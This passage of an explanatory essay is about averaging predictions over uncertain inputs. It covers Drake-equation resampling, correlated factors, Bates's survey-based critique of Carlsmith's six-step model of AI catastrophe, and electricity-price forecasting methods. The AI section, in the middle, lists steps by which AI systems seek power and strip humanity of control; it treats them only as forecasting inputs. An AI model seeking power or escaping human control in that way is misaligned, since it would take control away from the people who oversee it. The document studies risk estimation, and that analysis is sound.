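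Readers can dispute the input ranges because they are judgements rather than measurements. The distribution for the origin of life has the largest effect. Sandberg and colleagues set the other factors to the most optimistic values in the literature and still found a 41% chance that N is below 1. They also describe their median of one origin of life per planet as generous, and raising it by ten orders of magnitude made little difference.

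But the median hardly matters when the distribution is that wide. A standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude is a substantial claim, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance, because it implies a 42% chance that life starts on fewer than one in ten billion habitable planets. If the standard deviation is 5 orders of magnitude, with everything else unchanged, the chance that N is below 1 falls from 52% to roughly 30%, and the chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰ falls from 38% to about 1%. The model's conclusion that an empty galaxy should not be surprising is therefore fairly robust, but its result for the observable universe depends on the extreme width.

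Another objection is that the equation itself may be wrong, which no distribution for its factors can correct. If life can arise in places other than planets, for example, multiplying by the fraction of stars with planets wrongly excludes those places.

### Factors that move together

The rule that the mean of a product equals the product of the means holds only if the factors are uncorrelated. For two factors X and Y, the general formula is

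E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the factors tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Suppose each of two probabilities is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. Their product averages 0.25 if they are independent, 0.41 if they are always equal and 0.09 if they are always opposite.

The effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose an outcome requires six steps, and the probability of each is again either 0.1 or 0.9. If the six values are independent, the outcome has a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If they are all high or all low together, it is

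(0.1⁶ + 0.9⁶)/2 = 26.6%.

The connection matters even if a forecaster is unsure of it. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the six values move together, and they are otherwise independent, the probability is already 4.1%.

Forecasters sometimes try to account for dependence by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. This works only if they update their later estimates as though those steps had happened. In the example where all six values move together, the first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the high value becomes much more likely, so the chance of the second step rises to 82%. After two steps, the chance of the third is 89%, and it is about 90% for each of the rest. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 26.6%, while a forecaster who keeps using 50% for every step gets 1.6%.

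Sandberg and colleagues treated the Drake factors as independent. They also tested two possible sources of dependence, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilise many planets at once, and found that both had only a modest effect.

### Repeated events with one unknown probability

Dependence is strongest when every factor is the same unknown number. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, study this case through repeated events, such as flips of a coin with unknown bias. If θ is the probability of the event on each trial, the chance that it does not happen in the next k trials is the average of (1 − θ)ᵏ over the distribution of θ. This function is convex when k is 2 or more, so using the mean of θ makes this chance too low.

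In their example, the event has happened twice in five trials. With a standard starting distribution for θ, the updated mean is 5/12. The plug-in probability that the event happens in neither of the next two trials is (7/12)² = 0.340, while the correct probability is 0.375. The difference is exactly the variance of θ, 0.035. Over four trials the gap is larger, with a plug-in probability of 0.116 and a correct one of 0.186.

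The same effect makes joint failures more likely. Suppose four backup components of the same type each fail with a probability that averages 10%. If the probability is always 10%, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. If it is either 1% or 19%, depending on the quality of the batch, they all fail together 6.5 times as often.

More data shrink this gap, because the variance of θ is roughly inversely proportional to the number of past trials. After hundreds of trials, the plug-in prediction is accurate for the next few trials but can still be poor for a long run of them. Forecasters estimating the probability that life arises or that AI causes a catastrophe have no such series of trials.

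### A six-step model of AI catastrophe

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 as a chain of six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to use.
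4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause great damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential.

Carlsmith multiplied a point estimate for each step and got about 5%, later raising the overall figure to about 10%.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates applied Sandberg and colleagues' resampling method to a version of this model. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. The contest asked about the risk if advanced AI is built, so Bates dropped the first step. Bates also added a step requiring that nobody has instructed the AI to cause human extinction, to separate loss of control from deliberate misuse.

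The probabilities came from a survey of readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Of the 42 respondents, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. For each of 5,000 simulated estimates, Bates picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers.

Bates's headline estimate was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an AI that escapes human control. Bates also concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, since just over half of the simulated estimates were, though about 5% of them were 50% or higher.

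### Where the 1.6% comes from

Bates calculated the 1.6% from the 5,000 estimates by converting each estimate p to odds, p/(1 − p), taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same estimates was 9.65%.

The survey gives very different figures depending on how one combines the answers:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiplied | 18.7% |
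| Each respondent's six answers multiplied, then averaged | 17.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents and multiplied, then averaged | 9.65% |
| As in the second row, but with the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| As in the third row, but with the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Bates presented the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of accounting for uncertainty. But both figures use the geometric mean of odds, which gives different results when taken before multiplying (18.7%) and after (1.6%). With ordinary averages the difference nearly disappears. Multiplying the mean answers to the six questions gives 9.74%, and the simulation gives 9.65%, a gap Bates attributed to missing answers. This agreement follows from the product rule for independent factors. Uncertainty about the steps makes the distribution very skewed, but in this model it does not lower the overall probability of catastrophe.

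The Drake equation differs from Carlsmith's model because its product, N, is a number of civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is a nonlinear function of N. The product in Carlsmith's model is already the probability of the outcome, so it needs no further nonlinear transformation.

### Which average to use

Several readers objected to the geometric mean. One gave the example of a bet whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so the overall chance is 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 9%. At that probability the bet would lose $11 on average, so a gambler who used the geometric mean would turn down a good bet.

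Another reader showed that the 1.6% is inconsistent with the simulated distribution. In that distribution, the risk has a 7.6% chance of exceeding 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%.

Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for this kind of data, but accepted that there was also a case for the ordinary mean. There is some evidence for using the geometric mean of odds to pool forecasts, since it was more accurate than the mean or median of the forecasters' probabilities in two large comparisons. However, the 5,000 simulated estimates are random combinations of answers, which Bates used to represent uncertainty about the true values, rather than the opinions of 5,000 forecasters. The probability of an event under such uncertainty is the ordinary mean of the estimates.

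The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few very low answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% would have made the odds zero or infinite, so Bates had changed them to 1% and 99%. As a result, a respondent who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than one who answered 100%.

The three main summaries answer different questions:

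- The ordinary mean, 9.65%, is the probability of catastrophe if the simulated distribution is right. It is the number to use for expected losses.
- The geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, would be a reasonable pooled forecast if each simulated estimate were the opinion of a separate forecaster.
- The median, just under 3%, is the level that the risk is equally likely to be above or below, if "the risk" means the probability that someone who knew the right value for every step would give.

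Bates cared most about the distribution, writing that "means are misleading" for such uncertain chains. Bates compared the situation to buying a house that a careless electrician may have wired. Suppose the house has a 50% chance of fire each year if he did the work and a 1% chance otherwise. If there is an 18% chance that he did, the overall risk is about 10% a year. An insurer that knows nothing more should charge for a 10% risk, even though the house is probably safe. But the owner should find out who did the wiring, because the best response differs between the two cases.

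The comparison works because the owner can find out. Another reader pointed out that a survey cannot show whether the same is true of AI risk. One respondent may answer 50% because she thinks the problem is either easy or nearly hopeless and research could reveal which, while another may answer 50% because he thinks the outcome depends on events nobody can predict. Resampling treats the two answers identically, so the spread of the results reflects disagreement between respondents rather than what they could learn.

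### Optimists, pessimists and mixed answers

Mixing answers between respondents matters more if some people are optimistic about every step and others are pessimistic throughout. One critic imagined two forecasters, one who gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and another who gives each step 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation draws the probability for each step from either forecaster at random, the average falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Most of the simulated chains then combine answers from both forecasters in a way that neither believes.

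Bates called this the strongest objection to the essay. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would explain, mostly in correlations involving the question of how hard it is to make AI safe. But Bates considered the correlations too weak to change the main conclusion.

The mean was still much lower after mixing, at 9.65%, compared with 17.3% when each respondent's own answers are multiplied together and the results averaged. Missing answers may explain a little of the difference, but mixing seems to have removed nearly half of the estimated risk. Bates accepted an error of about that size, arguing that the estimates were uncertain by an order of magnitude anyway.

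Which figure is better depends on why the answers are correlated. If some respondents are just pessimistic, mixing their answers with others' removes a bias. But the answers may also be correlated because the steps have a common cause. An AI that is much more capable than expected would be more tempting to use, harder to make safe and harder to stop. In that case, mixing the answers makes the estimated risk too low.

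### A chain in which every step must occur

Carlsmith's model also assumes that catastrophe requires six things to all happen. The AI researcher Nate Soares argued in 2022 that one could instead assume catastrophe happens unless several things go right. This choice can affect the estimate far more than the probabilities assigned to the steps. With six independent steps, each with an average probability of 50%, the risk is 1.6% if all six are necessary for catastrophe and 98.4% if all six are necessary to prevent it.

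Critics of Bates's essay added that surveys make this problem worse. Many people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and some don't fully assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier steps have happened. If the right answer for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%, but respondents who cautiously answer 80% get a product of 26%. In a model where six things must go right to avoid disaster, the same caution would make the risk look too high.

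Bates tested the structure by merging some steps, leaving four. Extremely low results became rarer, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. This test could not address Soares's objection, because the shorter chain still required every step to happen. Bates replied that people who prefer another structure should publish a model with probabilities, since Carlsmith's was the only one available.

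In a later essay, Bates argued that AI risk researchers spend too much effort on their models' inputs and too little on their structure. To show this, Bates added time to Carlsmith's model. An AI catastrophe could now happen only before researchers found a way to make AI safe and before some unrelated disaster struck. This lowered the estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%.

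That model drew the dates at random from the survey answers but fixed the probability of each step at its mean. Bates noted that varying the probabilities as well would have made no difference. The starting point was therefore 9.8%, close to the ordinary mean from the first essay rather than the headline figure of 1.6%. The dates need a distribution because the result depends on which event comes first. In the survey, the median date for catastrophe was a few years before the median date for making AI safe, so a model using only those two dates would always put catastrophe first. About 20% of respondents expected the opposite order.

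More recent forecasts also sample their inputs. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025, came with a simulation of when AI will be able to replace human programmers. One of its methods adds up the times needed to reach successive milestones. Addition is linear, so uncertainty about one of these times would not bias the mean total, but the simulation also lets AI speed up its own development, which makes the model nonlinear. A commenter on the project's forecasts argued, much as Bates's second essay does, that basic assumptions, such as whether AI can rapidly improve itself, largely determine the conclusion, and that refining the input ranges therefore adds little.

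### Inputs that nobody can check

A more basic objection is that the probabilities in such chains are too unreliable to use at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with data on similar past events, with a well-founded theory, or with a record of good forecasts. Insurers have data on past car accidents. For asteroid impacts, astronomers combine data and theory to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of human extinction from AI have none of the three.

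In a 2022 tournament, experts spent months discussing such risks and trying to persuade each other, but few participants changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%.

A good record on other questions doesn't show who is right, because mistakes about very rare events barely affect ordinary scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. With a logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first score better, even though the second overestimates one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold.

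*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends the use of such forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the tournament because repeating it might give different numbers, but the reply treats this as an advantage, because changes in a crowd's forecast show how its assessment of a risk is developing. Its example is the months before Russia invaded Ukraine, when news outlets published contradictory predictions while a forecasting website gave a single probability that readers could follow. This is a good argument for forecasting an invasion within the next year, since everyone soon learns whether it happened, but a weaker one for forecasting human extinction by 2100, where a change in the forecast could reflect new evidence or just a change of mood.

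Sampling the inputs carries the respondents' uncertainty through the multiplication correctly, but it does not answer this objection, because nobody can check whether the resulting distribution is calibrated, as forecasters can for wind or electricity prices. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to research on such numbers, only to their use in public policy, where a government has to justify burdensome restrictions to people who disagree.

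Their objection weakens Bates's result more than Sandberg and colleagues'. The Drake inputs are just as hard to check, because nobody has data on how often life starts on other planets. But Sandberg and colleagues mainly argue that scientists know too little about the origin of life to be nearly certain that the galaxy contains other civilisations, and unreliable inputs support that argument. Bates used uncertain inputs to argue that the risk is probably below 3%, and that conclusion is only as reliable as the survey answers and the assumption that they are independent.

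## How to carry a predictive distribution through a model

Where outcomes soon become known, as with electricity demand, wind speed or sales, a forecaster can replace a plug-in prediction in four steps:

1. Forecast the input's whole distribution instead of a single number.
2. Compare past distributions with past outcomes to see whether they are calibrated.
3. Run the model at many possible values of the input, or at a few well-chosen ones.
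4. Report the summary of the results that the user needs.

The distribution can come from past forecast errors or a weather ensemble. *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025) reviews other methods for electricity prices, including Bayesian models, which update an initial distribution as data arrive. According to the review, many methods don't guarantee coverage, so a 90% interval may not contain 90% of outcomes.

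Forecasters check calibration mostly by counting how often outcomes exceed the stated quantiles. If the load exceeded its 0.9 quantile in 180 of the last 1,000 hours instead of about 100, the forecast's upper tail is too short. If the errors are normal with mean zero, the true standard deviation is 1.4 times the stated one. On the exponential supply curve, a forecaster who uses a standard deviation of 3 GW when the true one is 4.2 GW gets an expected price of 122 EUR/MWh instead of 160. Neighbouring hours tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 hours are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate days.

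A company that must keep enough cash for a bad day may need the 0.95 quantile of the model's output instead of the mean. If the model is an increasing function, running it once at the input's 0.95 quantile gives that quantile. *Distributional Holt-Winters* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a forecasting method on this rule. The method represents trend and season as increasing functions and applies them to every quantile of a distribution, so a trend can stretch one tail more than the other.

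### Several ways to average one price curve

The exponential supply curve, 92·exp(0.25(x − 30)), is convenient for testing the third step because the expected price can be calculated exactly. With a mean load of 30 GW and a standard deviation of 3 GW, it is 121.9 EUR/MWh.

Monte Carlo sampling draws random loads from the distribution, calculates the price at each and averages the prices. It works for any model and any distribution that a computer can draw from. The result has a random error, whose typical size is the standard error:

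standard error = (standard deviation of the results)/√n,

where n is the number of draws. Prices on this curve have a standard deviation of 106 EUR/MWh, so 100 draws leave a standard error of 10.6, about a third of the gap that the forecaster wants to measure. Reducing it to 1.06 takes 10,000 draws. A cheap improvement is to pair each draw with its mirror image, so that a load of 33 GW always comes with one of 27 GW. High and low prices then partly cancel, and the same accuracy needs only 43% as many draws.

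A quantile grid uses fixed points instead of random ones. Here each of five quantiles stands for a fifth of the probability:

| Quantile | Load, GW | Price, EUR/MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.2 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 28.4 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 30.0 | 92 |
| 0.7 | 31.6 | 136 |
| 0.9 | 33.8 | 241 |

The average of the five prices is 113.2, which is 8.7 too low. Almost all of the error comes from the top fifth of the distribution. The grid represents every load above 32.5 GW by a single price of 241, but the average price over those loads is 282, because the curve keeps steepening and some loads are far above 33.8 GW. The difference of about 42, multiplied by one fifth, accounts for 8.4 of the 8.7. Using ten quantiles raises the average to 117.0, and using a hundred raises it to 121.2.

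Gauss–Hermite points are more efficient because they have unequal weights. For a normal distribution, the three-point version uses the mean, with a weight of 2/3, and the two values √3 standard deviations from it, with weights of 1/6 each. In units of the standard deviation, the averages of the second and fourth powers are then

2·(1/6)·(√3)² = 1 and 2·(1/6)·(√3)⁴ = 3,

exactly as for the normal distribution. Odd powers average zero by symmetry, so the method is exact for every polynomial up to the fifth degree. On the supply curve, the points are 24.8, 30 and 35.2 GW, which give

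(2/3)·92 + (1/6)·(25.1 + 337.3) = 121.7.

The second-order formula adds ½ × 5.75 × 9 = 25.9 to the plug-in price, where 5.75 is the curvature at 30 GW, and gives 117.9. If the model has no convenient formula, a forecaster can estimate the curvature from three runs, one at the mean and one a distance h to either side:

f″(μ) ≈ [f(μ + h) + f(μ − h) − 2f(μ)]/h².

With h equal to √3 standard deviations, the corrected price is 121.7, exactly the same as the Gauss–Hermite answer. The wide step helps because it also captures how the curve steepens away from the mean.

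| Method | Model runs | Expected price, EUR/MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in prediction | 1 | 92.0 |
| Five equally weighted quantiles | 5 | 113.2 |
| Second-order formula | 1, plus the curvature | 117.9 |
| A hundred equally weighted quantiles | 100 | 121.2 |
| Three Gauss–Hermite points | 3 | 121.7 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 121.9, with a standard error of 1.1 |
| Exact answer | | 121.9 |

This ranking holds for a smooth curve and a normal input, but it changes for a phone tariff with a kink. If a customer's forecast use equals the allowance, with a standard deviation of 100 minutes and a price of 40 cents per extra minute, the expected charge is $15.96. The five quantiles give $14.45 and the three Gauss–Hermite points give $11.55, while the second-order formula doesn't apply. For an unfamiliar model, it is safer to use a fine grid or many draws, then double the number and check whether the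 answer changes.

### Several uncertain inputs

Residual load depends on both demand and wind, and separate forecasts of the two don't determine the expected price. Let the errors in demand have a standard deviation of 2.4 GW and those in wind output 1.8 GW. The variance of residual load is

2.4² + 1.8² − 2ρ·2.4·1.8,

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive if demand and wind tend to exceed their forecasts together. With normal errors and a mean residual load of 30 GW, the supply curve gives:

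| Correlation | Spread of residual load, GW | Expected price, EUR/MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 106.5 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 121.9 |
| −0.5 | 3.65 | 139.5 |

All three rows have the same marginal distributions, which describe demand and wind separately. The rows differ only in the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of demand and wind. Costs are highest when the correlation is negative, because high demand then tends to coincide with weak wind.

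Combining quantiles from separate forecasts is not a substitute for carrying the predictive distribution through the model. Taking the 0.9 quantile of demand and the 0.1 quantile of wind gives a residual load of 35.4 GW and a price of 353 EUR/MWh. If the errors are independent, the load exceeds that level only about 4% of the time, and its true 0.9 quantile is 33.8 GW, with a price of 241 EUR/MWh.

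The easiest way to preserve the dependence between forecast errors in demand, wind and solar output is to take all three errors from the same past hour and add them to the new forecasts. If the model also links different hours, the forecaster should draw whole days of errors. Monte Carlo sampling handles these joint draws easily, whereas a grid grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three points for each of ten inputs make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

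Calculating the mean prediction doesn't require a joint distribution if the inputs have separate effects that add up. The mean of g(X) + h(Y) is E[g(X)] + E[h(Y)] whether or not X and Y are related, so the marginal distributions are enough. If g and h are straight lines, the means of X and Y are enough.

### Which energy decisions need which forecast

A company can use the same reasoning to avoid producing an elaborate forecast that wouldn't improve its decisions. Beykirch, Janke and Steinke (2022), in *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets*, work out the simplest forecast that is sufficient for an operator who may own a power plant, wind or solar capacity and storage. The operator either fixes the quantity to buy or sell a day ahead, or submits a bidding curve, in which the quantity depends on the market price. In the table, "demand" means the operator's own demand minus its wind and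 solar output.

| Situation | Fixed quantity | Bidding curve |
|---|---|---|
| Known demand, no start-up costs | Mean price | No forecast |
| Known demand, start-up costs | Mean price | Joint distribution of prices in neighbouring hours |
| Uncertain demand, no storage or start-up costs | Mean price, marginal distributions of demand | Joint distribution of price and demand in each hour |
| Uncertain demand, start-up costs | Mean price, joint distribution of demand in neighbouring hours | Joint distribution of price and demand in neighbouring hours |
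| Uncertain demand, storage | Mean price, joint distribution of demand over all hours | Joint distribution of price and demand over all hours |

The mean price is enough in the middle column because the operator has already fixed the quantity, so revenue is linear in the price. The same is true for a battery that buys in some hours and sells in others on a fixed schedule.

Uncertain demand is different because the operator pays for any imbalance between the quantity it traded and the quantity it needed. If a shortage costs more per unit than a surplus brings in, the payment has a kink at zero imbalance, and its average depends on the whole distribution of demand. If the two rates are equal, the kink disappears and mean demand is enough to calculate the average payment.

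A forecast is unnecessary only for a plant that has no start-up costs and can submit a bidding curve. The operator offers its output at the cost of fuel, so the plant runs only when the price is higher than that, which is the best result whatever the distribution of prices. With start-up costs, this strategy may no longer be best, because it may be worth running at a small loss for an hour to avoid a restart.

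The joint distribution of demand in neighbouring hours may not always be enough when demand is uncertain and starting the plant is expensive. Whether to keep an unneeded plant running depends on how soon the operator will need it again, so the decision can depend on demand across three or more hours. A forecaster who already has joint draws for the whole day avoids this problem.

Beykirch and colleagues also simulated a plant that could run for two hours, to measure what better forecasts were worth. They compared bids based on the mean prices, on the two marginal distributions and on the correct joint distribution. Without start-up costs, the distributions added no value. Their value increased as start-up costs made up more of the total cost, but the joint distribution was significantly better than the marginal ones only when the two prices were very strongly correlated. The table therefore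 shows what an operator needs to make the best decision, but a simpler forecast may do almost as well.

### Measuring the gap in a machine-learned model

A machine-learned model has no simple formula whose curvature a forecaster can inspect. In models made of decision trees, the output changes in steps, so the second derivative between steps is zero and the second-order formula gives a gap of zero. A forecaster can instead estimate the gap by perturbing the inputs, running the model on each perturbed set and subtracting the original prediction from the average result.

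In *Machine-learned global glacier ice volumes*, Maffezzoli, Rignot and colleagues (2025) did this for a model that estimates glacier ice thickness. The model averages two tree-based models, and its 26 inputs include surface slope, ice speed and distance to the glacier's edge. They trained it on about 7 million thickness measurements from 1,661 glaciers, fewer than 1% of the world's total.

For each glacier, they drew 50 sets of random input errors. The standard deviation was 1°C for air temperature, for example, and 10 metres a year for ice speed in most regions. They ran the model on all 50 sets and mapped the resulting Jensen gap point by point.

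The gap was often negative, typically where the ice was thick and the surface nearly flat. The model relies heavily on slope, and Maffezzoli and colleagues suggest that slope errors cause most of the gap in these places. Making a gentle slope slightly steeper lowers the predicted thickness much more than making it slightly flatter raises it, so the average over both errors is lower than the original prediction.

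They conclude that input errors may make the predicted thickness too low. This is right if measured slopes scatter around the true slope, because predictions from the noisy slopes are then lower on average than the prediction from the true one. But a user has only one measured slope. If the true slope is equally likely to be steeper or flatter than measured, the expected thickness is lower than the original prediction, so the prediction is too high. The model was also trained on inputs with similar errors, so, like the German price models, its predictions may already account for part of the gap. The map is a good guide to where input errors matter, but adding the gap to the predictions or subtracting it from them would be risky.

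With 50 draws, the standard error of the mean is 14% of the standard deviation of the results, so a small gap at a single point may be noise. The method, as described, also treats errors in the inputs as uncorrelated, although the inputs include slopes measured over several distances on the same elevation map. An error in that map would change many of the slopes together.

### When the distribution is wrong

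Averaging over a poor distribution can give a larger error than ignoring uncertainty. On the exponential supply curve with a true spread of 3 GW, the plug-in price is 30 EUR/MWh too low. Assuming too small a spread still reduces this error. But assuming a spread above about 4 GW makes the price more than 30 EUR/MWh too high, and a spread of 6 GW gives a price of 283 EUR/MWh, which is 161 too high.

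A tail on the wrong side can move the prediction in the wrong direction. On the kinked supply curve from the electricity section, the price is zero at 25 GW, 50 EUR/MWh between 30 and 40 GW, and 200 EUR/MWh at 45 GW. If the load has a 90% chance of being 35 GW and a 10% chance of being 25 GW, the expected price is 45 EUR/MWh. A forecaster who mistakenly puts the unlikely value at 45 GW calculates 65, which is much further from the expected price than the plug-in price of 50.

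Real prices are also most sensitive to the tails of residual load. Agrawal and O'Sullivan compared British day-ahead prices in 2023 and 2024 with forecast residual load. Prices were negative only when the forecast load was below 5 GW, and they were negative in 10.1% of those hours. At 30 GW or more, the median price was £136.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and 40.3% of prices were above £150/MWh. Prices also varied much more at high loads, so a forecaster who underestimates the chance of reaching 30 GW underestimates both the chance of high prices and the range of possible prices.

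The usual score for a predictive distribution, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), may not reveal such a mistake because it averages over all hours, most of which are ordinary. It uses the same lopsided error as quantile regression. If the outcome is u above the forecast τ quantile, the error is τu, and if it is u below, the error is (1 − τ)u. The CRPS is twice the average of this error over all τ from 0 to 1. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error, since all the quantiles are the same number. The score rewards distributions that are narrow and still calibrated.

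Agrawal and O'Sullivan show how much this average can leave out. They forecast every hourly British day-ahead price in 2025 with several methods, including a neural network that processes sequences of data and a quantile regression forest, which builds its quantiles from past prices in similar conditions. A third method combined the forecasts from these two and a standard linear benchmark, with weights that varied by quantile. The last two columns show how often the actual price was inside the 90% interval.

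| Method | CRPS, £/MWh | All hours | Hours above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear benchmark | 6.52 | 89.3% | 6% |
| Quantile regression forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 71% |
| Neural network | 5.59 | 89.5% | 12% |
| Combination of all three | 5.14 | 90.0% | 65% |

The neural network had a slightly better CRPS than the forest, though the difference could be due to chance. The network's overall coverage was almost exactly right, but it missed nearly nine in ten of the highest prices. Agrawal and O'Sullivan suggest that the network learned a smooth upper tail from very few examples, while the forest kept the past year's price spikes in its distributions. However, the forest cannot forecast a price higher than any in its training data.

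The last column is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. Only 52 hours had prices above £200, and even a perfect forecast would probably cover fewer than 90% of them, because selecting the highest prices also selects the hours in which the price was surprisingly high. A forecaster could also improve this figure just by making every interval wider. But the forest also did better than the network on a fairer test, the average lopsided error of the 0.95 quantile over all hours, which was £1.22 for the forest and £1.39 for the network.

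Agrawal and O'Sullivan tried correcting the network's intervals afterwards by shifting the upper and lower limits according to errors over the previous 60 days. This raised overall coverage to exactly 90%, but coverage above £200 only rose from 12% to 19%, because the method moved the limits by the same amount in every hour of the day. Combining the forecasts worked much better because it widened the intervals in the hours when they were too narrow. The combined intervals were only 1% wider on average than the network's.

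These differences are crucial for someone who buys protection against prices above £200, because the payout, max(0, price − 200), depends entirely on the upper tail of the price distribution. Before using a distribution, a forecaster should therefore test it in the region where the model bends most, and select the test hours by forecast load rather than by the price that followed.

### Better scores and higher profits

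Instead of using scores, one could choose the forecast that earns the most money. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, tested this idea with seven forecasting models by simulating a 10 MWh battery that traded at German day-ahead prices from the end of 2018 to 2023.

When the battery's schedule maximised expected profit, the models with the best scores also led to the highest profits. When it instead maximised the average of the worst 25% or 10% of forecast profits, as a cautious trader might prefer, the most profitable forecast came from a linear model with resampled past errors. Yet that model's CRPS was 13.5 EUR/MWh, compared with 10.8 for the best-scoring models.

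That forecast earned more by taking risks that the trader had asked to avoid. In the most cautious setting, profits should have fallen below the model's 0.1 quantile on 10% of days, but they did so on about a third of days. With the best-scoring model, they did so on under a fifth of days. Total profit doesn't reflect this difference, so Hirsch and Ziel consider it unsuitable for comparing forecasts for a risk-averse trader.

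Profit is a weak test of a forecast even when risk doesn't matter. If a battery can charge fully in one hour and trades once a day, its operator only needs to know when to buy and when to sell. Two forecasts that lead the operator to the same hours give the same profit, even if one is badly wrong about every other hour. That forecast may then fail for a battery that takes four hours to charge, because its operator needs to know the four cheapest hours. Profit is therefore not a strictly proper score, meaning one that only the true distribution optimises on average.

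Some trading rules are even more profitable with dishonest forecasts. In one popular rule, the trader offers to buy at no more than a high quantile of the price in the cheap hour and to sell at no less than a low quantile in the expensive one, and trades only if the market meets both limits. Suppose the two prices are independent and normal, with means of 50 and 100 EUR/MWh and standard deviations of 10. If the limits are the true 0.75 and 0.25 quantiles, the trade happens 56% of the time and the average profit is 33 EUR/MWh, counting days without a trade as zero and ignoring battery losses. If the forecaster doubles the stated standard deviation, the looser limits let the trade happen 83% of the time and raise the average profit to 44 EUR/MWh. Hirsch and Ziel found the same pattern in simulations with these means and standard deviations.

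A company with one stable application can reasonably give most weight to its results in that application, but a strictly proper score is a better guide if the battery, the contract or its attitude to risk may change. Hirsch and Ziel suggest that a company could also use both tests, and have more confidence in a model that does well on both.

### When the model is wrong

Even a perfect input distribution doesn't correct errors in the model. Suppose the modeller of the exponential supply curve has overlooked an outage of 1 GW among the cheaper plants. The real price at any load is then the price the curve gives for 1 GW more, which is 28% higher. The true expected price is 156.5 EUR/MWh. Averaging the faulty curve over the correct distribution gives 121.9 EUR/MWh, which is better than the plug-in price of 92 but still about 35 too low.

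An error in the other direction can make the correction look harmful. If the modeller has instead overlooked 1 GW of cheap capacity, the true expected price is 94.9. The plug-in price of 92 is nearly right because two errors cancel, while averaging over the curve gives a price 27 too high. Someone who compared only the final predictions would reject the averaging, even though the mistake is in the curve.

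A forecaster can separate model error from the effect of forecast uncertainty by running the model on measured inputs. If the results are still wrong on average, the cause is the model or the measurements. The wind speeds at the Kuwaiti wind farm were measured, so uncertain forecasts could not have caused the large errors there. If the modeller knows that part of the curve is uncertain, perhaps because some plants may be unavailable, they can treat that part as another random input and vary it from draw to draw along with the load.
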